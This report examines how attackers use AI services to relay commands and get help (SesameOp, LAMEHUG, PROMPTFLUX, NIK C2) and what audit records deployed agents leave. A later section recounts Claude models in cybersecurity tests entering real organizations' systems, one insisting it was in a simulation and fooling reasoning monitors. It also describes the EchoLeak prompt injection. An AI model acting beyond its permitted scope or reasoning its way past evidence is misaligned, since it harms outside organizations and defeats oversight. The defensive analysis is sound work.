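In 2025, Microsoft found intruders using an OpenAI account to pass commands to computers they had broken into, much as other attackers had used Google Drive. The traffic went to OpenAI's real service, so its destination did not look suspicious. Researchers have also found malicious programs that contact AI services to ask a model for help. A provider that screens prompts might notice those requests, but the intruders' account had never sent a model any prompts.

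### How Microsoft found SesameOp

In July 2025, Microsoft's Detection and Response Team began investigating an intrusion that had already lasted several months. Microsoft concluded that the intruders wanted long-term access for espionage. It didn't name the victim.

The investigators worked mainly from the victim's computers. They found malicious processes relaying commands within the network and saw that the intruders had tampered with several of Microsoft's developer tools. They then searched for other developer tools that were loading unusual files, and one of those files was the program they named SesameOp.

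SesameOp connected to OpenAI's Assistants API, which developers used to build assistants on OpenAI's models. An API lets software use a service without a person visiting a website. The intruders used this one only for storage. They left commands in an OpenAI account, where SesameOp collected them and left the results.

Microsoft alerted OpenAI, which identified and disabled an API key and an account that the intruders had probably used. An API key is a secret code that identifies the account making a request. A review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had used no models.

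According to Microsoft, the intruders didn't exploit a flaw or a wrong setting in OpenAI's service, so there was nothing for OpenAI to patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor* noted that OpenAI expected to replace the Assistants API in August 2026. The replacement would stop this version of SesameOp from working, but intruders could misuse other services that store what customers send them.

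In its November 2025 report, Microsoft doesn't say how long SesameOp had been running, whether OpenAI had already noticed the account it used, or whether the victim had exempted OpenAI from inspection. The incident is good evidence that intruders can send commands through a trusted AI service, but not that an inspection exemption let them do it, since the victim may not have decrypted any of its traffic.

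### Why checks on prompts would have missed it

Many checks on AI use cover only prompts and replies. A company's data loss prevention software might scan prompts for customer records, while the provider's filters screen for requests to write malware. SesameOp would have passed both checks because it never sent a prompt to a model, so even a complete archive of prompts and replies would have contained nothing from the intruders' account.

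OpenAI must have had some other record, since the review established that the account had made a limited number of API calls. A log of API calls can show when an account made each request and which function it used, even if the contents are unreadable. A provider could use such a log to look for accounts that keep storing messages but never run a model. Some of these accounts would belong to developers testing unfinished apps, so there would be false alarms.

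Inspecting traffic at the victim's network gateway would have helped less than usual because SesameOp encrypted its commands and results before sending them. They would have stayed unreadable even after a proxy removed the TLS encryption.

But the proxy could have read the API key, which OpenAI's customers send with each request. A company that knows its own keys could check for requests that use someone else's. It loses that check too if it exempts traffic to OpenAI from inspection.

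### Checking which programs contact the service

Microsoft published a search that customers of its device-monitoring product can run on their own logs. It works in three steps:

1. It finds every logged connection from the company's devices to the address of OpenAI's API.
2. It groups the connections by the program that opened them.
3. For each program, it counts the connections, the days on which they occurred and the devices involved.

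The search doesn't require decryption because the device already records which program opened a connection and its destination. It therefore works just as well when the company has exempted OpenAI from inspection.

Suppose the search finds a coding agent on 300 laptops, a reporting script on four servers, and a developer tool on one server that has contacted OpenAI on 58 of the past 60 days. The first two are easy to explain. An analyst can ask the server's owner about the third, and if nobody knows why the tool needs OpenAI, the security team can examine the machine. Even if the company sends OpenAI a million requests a day, they might come from only a dozen or so programs, few enough to check by hand.

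A familiar program name doesn't rule out a problem, since SesameOp's operators had tampered with genuine Microsoft tools. The analyst needs to know whether the program has a reason to contact OpenAI from that machine. This is harder to judge at a software company, where dozens of tools may use AI services legitimately.

The search covers only devices with the monitoring software and goes back only as far as their logs. It is also limited to OpenAI's API, so a company would need similar searches for other providers.

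Nor would the search catch an accounts clerk pasting suppliers' bank details into ChatGPT, because her browser is supposed to contact OpenAI.

Without device logs, a company can do a rougher version of the search at its network gateway, which can identify the computer but not the program. That may be enough for a server with only one function. For example, a payroll server that suddenly starts contacting an AI provider is worth investigating, though the company can only spot this if the gateway records exempted traffic. Microsoft also advised organizations to set their firewalls and proxies to limit unauthorized access to services. A company could block servers that don't need AI from reaching it.

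### LAMEHUG and PROMPTFLUX

In the same month that Microsoft found SesameOp, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, discovered a program that queried an AI model for commands. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the agency received reports on July 10 of suspicious emails impersonating ministry officials. The emails went from a compromised account to government bodies, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that oversees CERT-UA. The attachment contained the program, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG.

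CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), published on July 17, linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by the Russian state. LAMEHUG collected details of the infected computer and copied documents from it. It described each task to a model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and ran the commands the model returned. The program itself didn't contain those commands.

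Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that Google discovered the program in June and describes it as the first malware Google had seen querying an AI model in a live operation. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalog of attack methods, also lists the program as the first known malware to build AI directly into an attack.

LAMEHUG sent the stolen documents to a server that the attackers controlled, not to Hugging Face. An analyst who inspected only the AI traffic would have seen the requests for commands but not the theft. The requests might not have looked alarming, because IT staff also ask models how to list a computer's hardware or copy a folder of documents. The better clue was on the device, where a program disguised as an image generator was searching through people's files.

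Google Threat Intelligence Group thought LAMEHUG probably used stolen keys to reach Hugging Face. If so, Hugging Face's records would have pointed first to the keys' rightful owners. Google's account of the case doesn't mention any action by Hugging Face.

Google had more control over PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program it identified in early June 2025, because it used Google's own model, Gemini. PROMPTFLUX was designed to prompt Gemini for new versions of its own code that antivirus software wouldn't recognize. The copies Google examined were unfinished, and their developer had disabled the function that would have replaced the old code with the new. Google concluded that the program couldn't yet compromise a device or a network.

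Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Google had disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX. Google also used what it learned to improve Gemini and the classifiers that screen for misuse, so that the model would refuse similar requests. The report describes copies of the program but doesn't say whether Gemini's logs helped Google find it.

### What a provider can learn from a prompt

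A provider can learn about an attacker from prompts it can read. In another case in Google's report, an Iranian state hacking group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign. SesameOp's messages were encrypted, so OpenAI would not have learned comparable details by reading them.

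Prompts are less reliable evidence of intent. Google found attackers who claimed to be in security competitions, and acknowledged that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. The victim's employer may be better able to judge, because it knows which of its computers are used for work that involves such questions.

| | Account used for storage | Model asked for help |
|---|---|---|
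| Example | SesameOp | LAMEHUG, PROMPTFLUX |
| What the provider can read | Times, accounts and types of request, but not encrypted contents | The prompt and the reply as well |
| What the provider can do | Look for odd patterns of use and disable the account | Refuse the request, improve its filters and disable the account |
| What a company can see without decryption | Which program contacted the provider | Which program contacted the provider |

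The last row is the same for both, so Microsoft's method of checking programs could help in either case. A company would only have to know that an unexpected program was using the AI service, not what the intruders wanted from it.

### Two programs from 2026

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets without anyone directing it. The program can ask up to four commercial AI models what to do next and then follow the most common answer. Fetterman works for Talos, Cisco's security research group, which named the program.

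Talos had no confirmation that anyone had used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack. The public copy contained placeholder API keys, so Talos never saw the whole process run and based its account on the program's code and some development versions. The threat is plausible, since Talos connected the developer to posts on criminal forums, but it is unclear how well the program would work.

According to *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026), Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM by searching records about suspicious files, without monitoring anyone's traffic. It looked for traces of AI use, such as providers' addresses, stored prompts and parts of API keys. The records included text extracted from the files and notes on how they behaved in tests, so the researchers didn't need to download or run the files at this stage.

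Fetterman argues that attackers inevitably leave such traces. That may be true of the programs themselves, but researchers using this method can find only programs in collections they can search. SesameOp might not have appeared in any such collection until someone examined the victim's computers.

Talos researchers recommended detecting CLOSEDQUORUM by looking at combinations of behavior on the device, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026). Blocking AI services wouldn't be their preferred defense, because legitimate software uses them too. Many programs contact one AI provider, but few contact several while also reading the part of Windows memory that holds login details. Looking for this combination adds useful evidence to Microsoft's list of programs, especially at companies where AI use is common.

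Depending on AI providers also has drawbacks for an attacker. Decipher quotes Fetterman on some, including model refusals and limits on requests per account. Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, agrees that providers may have traces of such requests, but cautions that this doesn't establish what each provider can see or whether any had detected CLOSEDQUORUM. If nobody had used the program with working keys, there may have been nothing to detect.

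Talos had stronger evidence that NIK C2, a set of tools for controlling other people's computers, was in use. Raghuprasad (2026) reports in *NIK C2* that Talos found an active server for the tools and concluded with moderate confidence that they were fully functional and more than a proof of concept. An attacker can use them to steal data from a victim's computer and send a request from that computer for an OpenAI model to analyze the data.

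NIK C2 also looks for a victim's API key if the attacker doesn't supply one. Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, explains that OpenAI would then bill the victim and record the victim's key in its access logs. The logs would be accurate about the account, but an investigator who relied on them alone might blame the wrong people.

In this case the victim company could notice signs that OpenAI might miss, because it knows what its own software is supposed to do. An unexpected rise in its bill, or requests at hours when that software doesn't run, could lead it to the infected computer. NIK C2 also has to contact the attackers' server, which gives the victim another connection to look for.

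Security firms demonstrated similar misuse of other AI products in 2026.

### How few cases are confirmed

The table brings together who noticed each program and what evidence they had.

| Case | Who noticed | Observation point | Records that existed | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Microsoft's incident responders, July 2025 | Device | Files and processes on the victim's computers; some record of API calls at OpenAI | OpenAI disabled a key and an account after Microsoft's report |
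| LAMEHUG | Google, June 2025; CERT-UA, July 2025, after reports of suspicious emails | Emails and their attachment for CERT-UA; not stated for Google | The emails and the program | No reported action by Hugging Face |
| PROMPTFLUX | Google, June 2025 | Not stated | Copies of the program | Google disabled the assets and improved Gemini and its filters |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Talos, reported September 2026 | None of the four; a search of records about suspicious files | The program's code and development versions | No reported action |
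| NIK C2 | Talos, reported October 2026 | None of the four; copies of the program and the attackers' server | Copies of the program and details of the server | No reported action |

No one is known to have discovered any of these cases by inspecting traffic at a company's gateway. That isn't strong evidence against inspection, because Microsoft's team examines computers after break-ins and Talos studied copies of malware, so they were likely to find programs in those places. A company whose gateway blocked something similar might never have published a report.

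Researchers have confirmed the use of only two of the five programs, SesameOp and LAMEHUG, in real operations. Only SesameOp is known to have used an AI account to relay commands. NIK C2 has probably been used in real operations too, although Talos reported an active server and working software rather than a particular victim.

Longer lists of "AI malware" can make the problem look more common than the evidence supports. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five programs and classed three as observed in operations. Only one of the three, LAMEHUG, was built to query a hosted model itself. Another contained text meant to mislead AI security tools, and the third used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords and other secrets.

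Newly reported malicious programs show attackers' growing interest in using models during attacks, but they don't add to the evidence that attackers use AI accounts as storage. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* covers HONESTCUE, which requests code from Gemini, though Google hadn't linked it to any specific attack campaign. Google later described PROMPTSPY as a sign of a shift toward more autonomous attacks. In October 2026, *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) reported on VOLTA, which steals credentials and uses models to rank its victims' most valuable assets.

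Attackers may rarely use AI services to relay commands because ordinary cloud storage already works for many of them and an AI provider can disable their account. But most cases may also go unnoticed. The intruders behind SesameOp had been in the victim's network for months, and investigators found the program only because they were already searching the computers for something else. One confirmed case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

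A company can decide what to do without knowing how common the problem is. One that already monitors its devices can easily list the programs that contact AI services, and one confirmed case is reason enough to do so. Decrypting all AI traffic just to catch another SesameOp would be harder to justify, since the commands would still be unreadable.

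## What records deployed agents leave

The malware in these incidents ran without the victims' knowledge, so nobody had arranged to record what it did. A company that buys an agent for its own staff can arrange in advance to keep an activity log, if the provider offers one. An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, with times and identities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all offer business customers something close to this, but each leaves out some sessions or details, and the coverage has changed quickly.

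### How Cowork's records changed in 2026

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can read and change files in folders that a user connects, browse the web and use connectors. It is separate from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which uses some of the same technology. Anthropic's *Release notes* date Cowork's first preview to January 12, 2026, when it ran on the user's own computer.

By late March, companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans could use Cowork, but they had almost no central record of what it did. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that its activity was missing from all three of the usual sources:

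- audit logs, which list the actions of members and administrators but not their conversations
- the Compliance API, which lets a company's own software retrieve conversations for review
- data exports, which are bulk copies of an organization's data

Cowork kept its conversation history on each user's computer, where administrators couldn't manage or export it. Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. MintMCP's *Claude Cowork Audit Logging Gap* (2026) pointed out that after a successful attack, a company might be unable to tell which files the agent had opened. MintMCP, which sells a logging product, called the gap an architectural limitation, but Anthropic closed most of it within five months.

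Companies had a partial record through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending data about a program's activity to a server called a collector. In March, it could show them usage, costs and tool activity, though Anthropic cautioned that it didn't replace audit logging. On April 9, Anthropic made Cowork generally available on all paid plans. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced new OpenTelemetry events that record tool and connector calls, files read or modified, and whether a person approved each action or the software did so automatically.

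On July 7, Anthropic brought Cowork to the web and to phones and began running sessions on its own machines, in beta. An agent could now keep working after the user closed her laptop, but the laptop and her company's network could record less of what it did.

On August 11, Anthropic extended the Compliance API to Cowork and Claude Code in a beta for Enterprise customers, as described in its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Each session has one transcript that combines prompts, responses and tool calls with times and a verified user identity. *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from the AI monitoring vendor Harmonic Security, says the beta ended on August 26. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* still called the coverage a beta after that date, but the main reference for the transcripts had dropped the label by November.

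Cowork was therefore on general release for four months before a company could retrieve a transcript. The API doesn't list sessions on users' machines that ended before capture began, so a company investigating a Cowork task from May would have only the OpenTelemetry events it had collected and any history still on the employee's computer.

### What the telemetry includes

Cowork exports no OpenTelemetry events until an administrator enters the address of a collector. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, each tool call then produces an event with the tool's name, whether the call succeeded and how long it took. A shared identifier links every event to the prompt that caused it, so an analyst can follow the agent's work step by step.

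By default, logs from current versions leave out the text of prompts and replies and the inputs to tools. An analyst would learn that the agent used a file tool at 2:15 p.m., but not which file it opened. The company can include this content by changing a setting on each managed device, but logs of sessions started on the web or a phone never include it. Some older versions of the desktop app logged it by default, so a company that hadn't changed the setting might find confidential prompts in its logs.

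Events from cloud sessions can also be missing from the collector without an obvious sign. Anthropic's servers send these events, so the collector must be reachable from the public internet. If it isn't, according to Anthropic's administrator reference, the settings page still accepts the address and users' computers can still send events to it, but cloud sessions send none. A company that set up a collector inside its own network in April would have seen events arriving as usual after July and could easily have assumed they covered everything.

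### What the transcripts include and leave out

The transcripts contain much more, including prompts, replies, tool calls and the text that tools return. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the company assembles transcripts of sessions on users' machines from the requests that reach its models, without installing anything on the device. By default, the API cuts each tool's input and each text result at 10,000 bytes, a few pages, but a reviewer can ask for up to about a megabyte.

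These transcripts show what the user asked Claude to do and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". If an agent ran a script that deleted 200 files, the transcript would contain the command and any output returned to the model. If the script deleted the wrong files but reported success, only a record on the device would show the mistake.

The transcript shows images and PDFs as placeholders. For a web search, it keeps the query but not the results. It also leaves out the model's "thinking", the reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers.

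The API doesn't return any transcript for some sessions:

- Claude Code sessions that use an API key from Anthropic's developer console
- Claude Code sessions run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry
- Claude Code sessions on cloud machines instead of the user's computer
- sessions on users' machines under zero data retention, Anthropic's commitment not to store prompts and responses once it has processed a request

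If a developer used Claude Code through her company account in the morning and through Amazon in the afternoon, a search of the transcripts would find only the morning's work, even though she used the same laptop. Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's developer platform get even less, because the Compliance API provides administrative and file events but no prompts or responses. These companies can keep their own records, and since October 14 they have been able to export traces of requests and agent sessions through OpenTelemetry, in beta, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

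When a reviewer requests the transcript of a session on a user's machine, the API returns the same "not found" error if the session never existed, if it belongs to an organization that the reviewer's key can't read, if zero data retention applied, or if the transcript has expired. Within a transcript, the label "not captured" can also cover content that Anthropic has stored but withholds under its own data policies. An investigator therefore can't treat either the error or the label as evidence that nothing happened.

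Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions on users' machines for six years, unless the customer has set its own period. The limit is 30 days for organizations that have turned on its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so a hospital would need to export transcripts within that time to be able to investigate older sessions. Cowork sessions in the cloud have no default retention period.

A company also has to turn on the Compliance API before it needs the records. In a course for administrators, Anthropic warns that gaps from before recording starts can't be filled in later. The ordinary audit log is a poor fallback because its export covers only the past 180 days and, as Anthropic notes, leaves out the titles and content of chats. Harmonic Security found that the log also has no Cowork events.

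Anthropic can also change what old records show. On September 24, it removed file names and document titles from the Compliance API's activity feed, including from past entries. Reviewers with the right permission can still look up a name by its identifier. But a company that had built a file-name search on the feed would have had to change it, and would still have the original entries only if it had saved copies.

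### Who gets the records

Transcripts require an Enterprise plan, so a company on the cheaper Team plan has to rely mainly on OpenTelemetry. According to Harmonic Security, as of September Anthropic ran Cowork in the cloud by default for Team customers but not for Enterprise customers. The smaller companies that tend to buy Team plans were therefore more likely to have agents working on Anthropic's machines and less able to find out what those agents had done.

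None of these records cover an employee's personal account. Enterprise customers can block personal accounts by having a proxy add the company's identifier to every request to Anthropic, which then refuses other accounts. The proxy can add the identifier only if it decrypts the traffic. A company that exempts traffic to Anthropic from inspection loses this control, and an agent running under a personal account then leaves no records that the company can retrieve from Anthropic.

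Many security vendors, including Microsoft, Cloudflare and Check Point, have built products that read the Compliance API. A company can use them to search for leaked customer records without decrypting any traffic. Transcripts usually take a few minutes to appear, so these products can report a leak but not stop it.

Enterprise customers can block prompts with Anthropic's "inference hooks", which came out of beta on October 20. The hooks send each prompt to a server run by the customer or its security vendor, and that server allows or refuses the prompt before Claude answers. This could replace much of what an inspecting gateway does for prompts, and it would also work when employees are at home.

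### OpenAI's and Microsoft's equivalents

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI launched a Compliance Logs Platform for enterprise customers that included logs of Codex use. The platform supplies the logs within minutes, as files that don't change once written. OpenAI's *Governance* lists the logs' contents as prompts, responses, the user, the time and the model.

Tool calls aren't on that list, but Elastic, whose software imports the logs, includes them among the Codex activity it collects. Elastic also lists runs and connector calls by workspace agents (custom agents in ChatGPT), as well as requests to connected apps and the apps' responses.

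As with Anthropic, log coverage depends on how the user signs in. OpenAI requires its own staff to use Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, so their activity is available in the logs. Codex use through a personal account would presumably not appear there.

Codex can also export events through OpenTelemetry. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Governance APIs*, explains that these events include decisions about tools, but include prompt text only if the company turns that setting on. He recommends leaving it off unless the security team has approved it, because developers sometimes paste passwords into prompts. Administrators can control the setting centrally for every developer.

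Microsoft automatically records Copilot activity for any organization that has auditing turned on, at no extra charge. According to Microsoft, each entry lists the user, the time, the app and the files or other resources that Copilot used. For each resource, the entry can also show whether Copilot read, created or modified it, what sensitivity label it had, if any, and whether a policy blocked access. Cowork's telemetry gives less detail about files by default.

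The audit entries identify each message without including its text. Administrators can find the text in separate compliance records in users' mailboxes, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) shows. The article also describes how keeping so much can be a drawback in a lawsuit. If a record shows that Copilot opened a file while looking for an answer, the other side might demand that file, even if the employee never saw it.

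Microsoft can also log employees' use of other companies' AI apps, but customers have to turn the feature on and pay for each record.

| Record | Plan | Tool calls | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork and Claude Code transcripts | Claude Enterprise | Inputs and text results, shortened by default | Six years by default on users' machines; no default period for Cowork in the cloud |
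| Cowork's OpenTelemetry events | Claude Team and Enterprise | Names, times and success; inputs if turned on | The customer stores them |
| OpenAI's compliance logs | ChatGPT Enterprise | Codex tool calls and workspace agents' connector calls | No period given in OpenAI's Codex guidance |
| Copilot audit records | Microsoft plans with standard auditing | Files and other resources used, and plugins | 180 days by default |
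| Microsoft's records of other AI apps | Pay-as-you-go | Interactions with the app | 180 days |

A company that uses all three providers would need to combine records with different contents and retention periods. If it discovered an incident eight months later, it might still have the Cowork transcripts but not the Copilot entries, unless it had exported those.

### The file names missing from Copilot's log

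On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that the audit log sometimes didn't show that Copilot had opened a file it summarized. He found the problem by accident while testing a product that relied on the log.

The reference to the file was missing. When Copilot opens a file for someone, the log is meant to record a Copilot interaction instead of the user opening the file, so there was no ordinary file-access entry to fall back on. If an employee had used Copilot to read confidential plans before leaving for a competitor, her former employer might have had no record of which files she had seen.

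Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. He recounts in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Copilot's behavior had already changed by July 10, while Microsoft still listed the report as one it was trying to reproduce. Microsoft later told him the full fix would arrive on August 17 and he could publish from August 18.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". It didn't issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, because customers had nothing to install. On August 14, it told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers either.

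The fix seems to have worked. A few days after Korman published, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarize a document in a way that would previously have left the file out of the audit record, and the record included it. This was only one test, and it couldn't show whether older entries were complete. Korman thought any organization that had used Copilot before August 18 might have gaps in its log.

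He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier, so the flaw may have affected customers' logs for at least a year.

Microsoft's reason for not issuing a CVE makes sense for most automatic fixes, since a customer with nothing to install may have little use for a warning. It doesn't hold for a flaw in a log, because the fix doesn't fill the earlier gaps. A hospital that had relied on the log to show who had read a patient's file needed to know that it might be wrong. Microsoft did notify customers when it lost their logs in September 2024.

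### When the provider connects to the customer

A company must decide whether to trust traffic coming from a provider, as well as traffic going to it. An agent on the provider's machines may need to open the company's database or code repository, and its requests arrive from the provider's network. The easiest way to let these requests in is to allowlist the provider's internet addresses at the firewall.

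OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* publishes addresses for use in allowlists, but warns that they identify traffic from "an OpenAI-operated network, not a specific user or workspace". OpenAI says an allowlist doesn't replace checks on who is making a request and what they are allowed to do.

Suppose a company opens its purchase-order server to these addresses so that the accounts clerk's ChatGPT agent can reach it. Requests made for other OpenAI customers can come from the same addresses. If the server checks nothing else, it cannot distinguish the clerk's requests from those of a colleague or a stranger.

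The company's own records also become much less useful. Its firewall would log an OpenAI address for every request, so an investigator couldn't trace a request to a person. Blocking that address to stop one misused account would cut off everyone else. A rule that flags sign-ins from unfamiliar places would help little, because every request would come from the provider's network wherever the user was.

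OpenAI recommends two further checks for ChatGPT apps. With mutual TLS, both ends of a connection present certificates, so the server can confirm that it is talking to ChatGPT. This doesn't identify the user, so for apps that must do that, OpenAI recommends OAuth 2.1, a standard under which users sign in and authorize the access. The server can then apply each user's own permissions and log their names.

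An address list is still useful as an extra barrier if the company keeps it current and narrow. OpenAI's addresses can change. OpenAI also publishes separate lists for ChatGPT integrations and for Codex in the cloud, so a company that uses only Codex doesn't need to allow the addresses on both.

Address checks work better when the AI service checks where requests come from. Since November 5, a beta feature has let customers of Anthropic's developer platform restrict access to their organization to IP addresses they choose. If a company lists only its own offices' addresses, a stolen API key is much less useful elsewhere. The addresses are good evidence here because one company controls them all.

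Some agents act under their own accounts, which makes it harder to identify who asked for the work. Claude Tag, which works in Slack channels, reaches other services through service accounts, so those services' logs show the agent's account rather than the employee who made the request. To identify the employee, an investigator would need to match the service's log with Anthropic's transcript, which can record who sent each message, though the sender field is sometimes blank.

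### What the records showed about four intrusions

In 2026, Anthropic discovered from its own records four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The incidents show how long a serious problem can go unnoticed in a provider's records. They aren't a guide to how often customers' agents misbehave, because the tests ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models.

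On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. In response, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later, and the day after that it found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that two of the three affected organizations hadn't noticed anything, and that Anthropic hadn't yet managed to reach the third.

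That search missed an incident from January because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic reported in its September assessment that it found the incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The transcripts had existed for about seven months by then.

Anthropic then searched far more widely, in two stages:

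1. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. This flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%.
2. It used Claude to review the flagged transcripts. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

This is reassuring, although Anthropic relied on its own model to judge related models' behavior. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

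Network records could have revealed the problem much sooner, because even one outside connection is a warning sign in a test that is supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped.

But network records couldn't have shown why the models carried on. The transcripts recorded their stated reasons, which differed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped after eventually concluding that its target was real. A network log might have shown when it stopped, but not that conclusion. Claude Mythos 5 kept asserting that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

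A model's stated reasoning can also mislead investigators. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' descriptions of their surroundings as simulated and called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

Anthropic now considers the models' reasoning biased toward continuing the task, partly because of experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous.

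When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the same claim that nothing real was at risk. They caught the other incidents they were tested on. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior.

Customers investigating their own agents couldn't examine the model's reasoning, because Compliance API transcripts omit it. They would have the tool calls and results, which are probably more important. An investigator who had only Mythos 5's actions would know less about its motives, but couldn't be persuaded by its reasoning that the targets were simulated.

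### The invoice agent's records

The accounts clerk's agent read an invoice file from her laptop, sent the contents to a model, searched the web for a supplier's new name, and opened the purchase orders on a cloud drive. The table shows which of those steps each provider's records would include if she used its product.

The table assumes that the user has a work account on a plan that includes the records, that her company turned them on beforehand, and that Cowork runs on her laptop. For Copilot, it assumes that all the files are in Microsoft's cloud storage. The OpenAI column is based partly on Elastic's list of events, so it shows what the logs cover but not how much detail each entry has.

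| Step | Cowork transcript | Cowork OpenTelemetry, default settings | OpenAI's compliance logs | Copilot audit record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice file | The tool call and the file's text, or a placeholder for a PDF | The tool's name and the path of the connected folder | The tool call, if she uses Codex | The file's name and location |
| Send the contents to the model | The prompt and the reply | That she sent a prompt, and the model used | The prompt and the response | Identifiers for the messages, but no text |
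| Search the web | The query, but not the results | That a tool ran | The tool call, if Codex logs searches that way | The plugin used, if any |
| Open the cloud drive | The connector call and the text that came back | That a tool ran | The connector call, if she uses a workspace agent | The names and locations of the files |

The transcript helps most with the cloud drive, because the connection between the drive and Anthropic never crosses the company's network. The company can compare the connector calls in the transcript with the accesses in the drive's own log. If the log shows that the agent opened 40 files and the transcript accounts for only 12, someone should find out why.

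The web search remains harder to check. Suppose the supplier hadn't changed its name, and the agent had matched the invoice to a fraudster's company after reading a fake announcement. The transcript would show what the agent searched for and what it told the clerk, but unless the reply named the page, the company might never learn where the false information came from.

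## Proposals for logging tool calls at the provider

More detailed logging could fill gaps like the missing search results in the accounts clerk's transcript. Researchers have proposed that providers keep fuller records of what agents do, and that outside services keep matching records. A hosted tool runs on the provider's machines, so the provider is the obvious place to log it. But customers then depend on the provider for evidence about its own product.

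### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose three measures for learning where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assign most of the work to "deployers", the companies that run agents and serve them to users, because these companies can already see an agent's inputs and outputs. For the clerk's agent, the deployer is the AI provider.

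An agent identifier is a label that the provider attaches to an agent's requests. It could show only that an agent is involved, or it could identify a particular agent and link to an "agent card" listing its model, permissions and user. A purchase-order server can't determine from OpenAI's published addresses which customer a request is for, but it could do so from an identifier. The provider would have to attach the identifier, and the server would have to read and store it. The server would also need some protection against forgeries, for which Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods like those used to verify software.

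Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so the provider can stop a harmful action. The provider doesn't have to keep a log, which makes monitoring easier for customers with confidential data to accept. It works best for clear rules, such as spending limits or a ban on certain tools. A monitor might block an agent that tried to send out bank details, but it would probably allow an ordinary search that returned a fake announcement.

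Chan and colleagues want both the provider and the outside service to keep activity logs for later investigation. The provider's log better shows how a tool affected the agent, while the service's log better shows what the agent did to the service. When the clerk's agent opens the cloud drive, both companies can record the event. When it runs code in the provider's own sandbox, the provider also operates the tool, so there may be no second record to compare.

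Providers could log more detail where the risk is higher, from summaries or samples for routine work to a complete record for an agent in a dangerous setting. Some harms also take a long time to appear. A hiring agent's bias might become visible only after it had screened thousands of applicants, and by then a provider that keeps logs only briefly would have deleted the records of the early decisions.

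Chan and colleagues offered these measures as options to study and didn't call for immediate adoption. Several companies have since built commercial versions of the logs. Identifiers that outside services can check would take more coordination because a provider can't introduce them alone.

### What an investigator would need

In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let instructions hidden in an email make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what happened, but not in enough detail to show why Copilot complied. It may have treated the instructions as a genuine request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

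Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use this case to argue for keeping more than prompts and replies. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, and they sort causes into three groups:

- system factors, such as the training data or the software around the model
- contextual factors, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a false web page
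- cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, makes a poor decision, or carries out a good one badly

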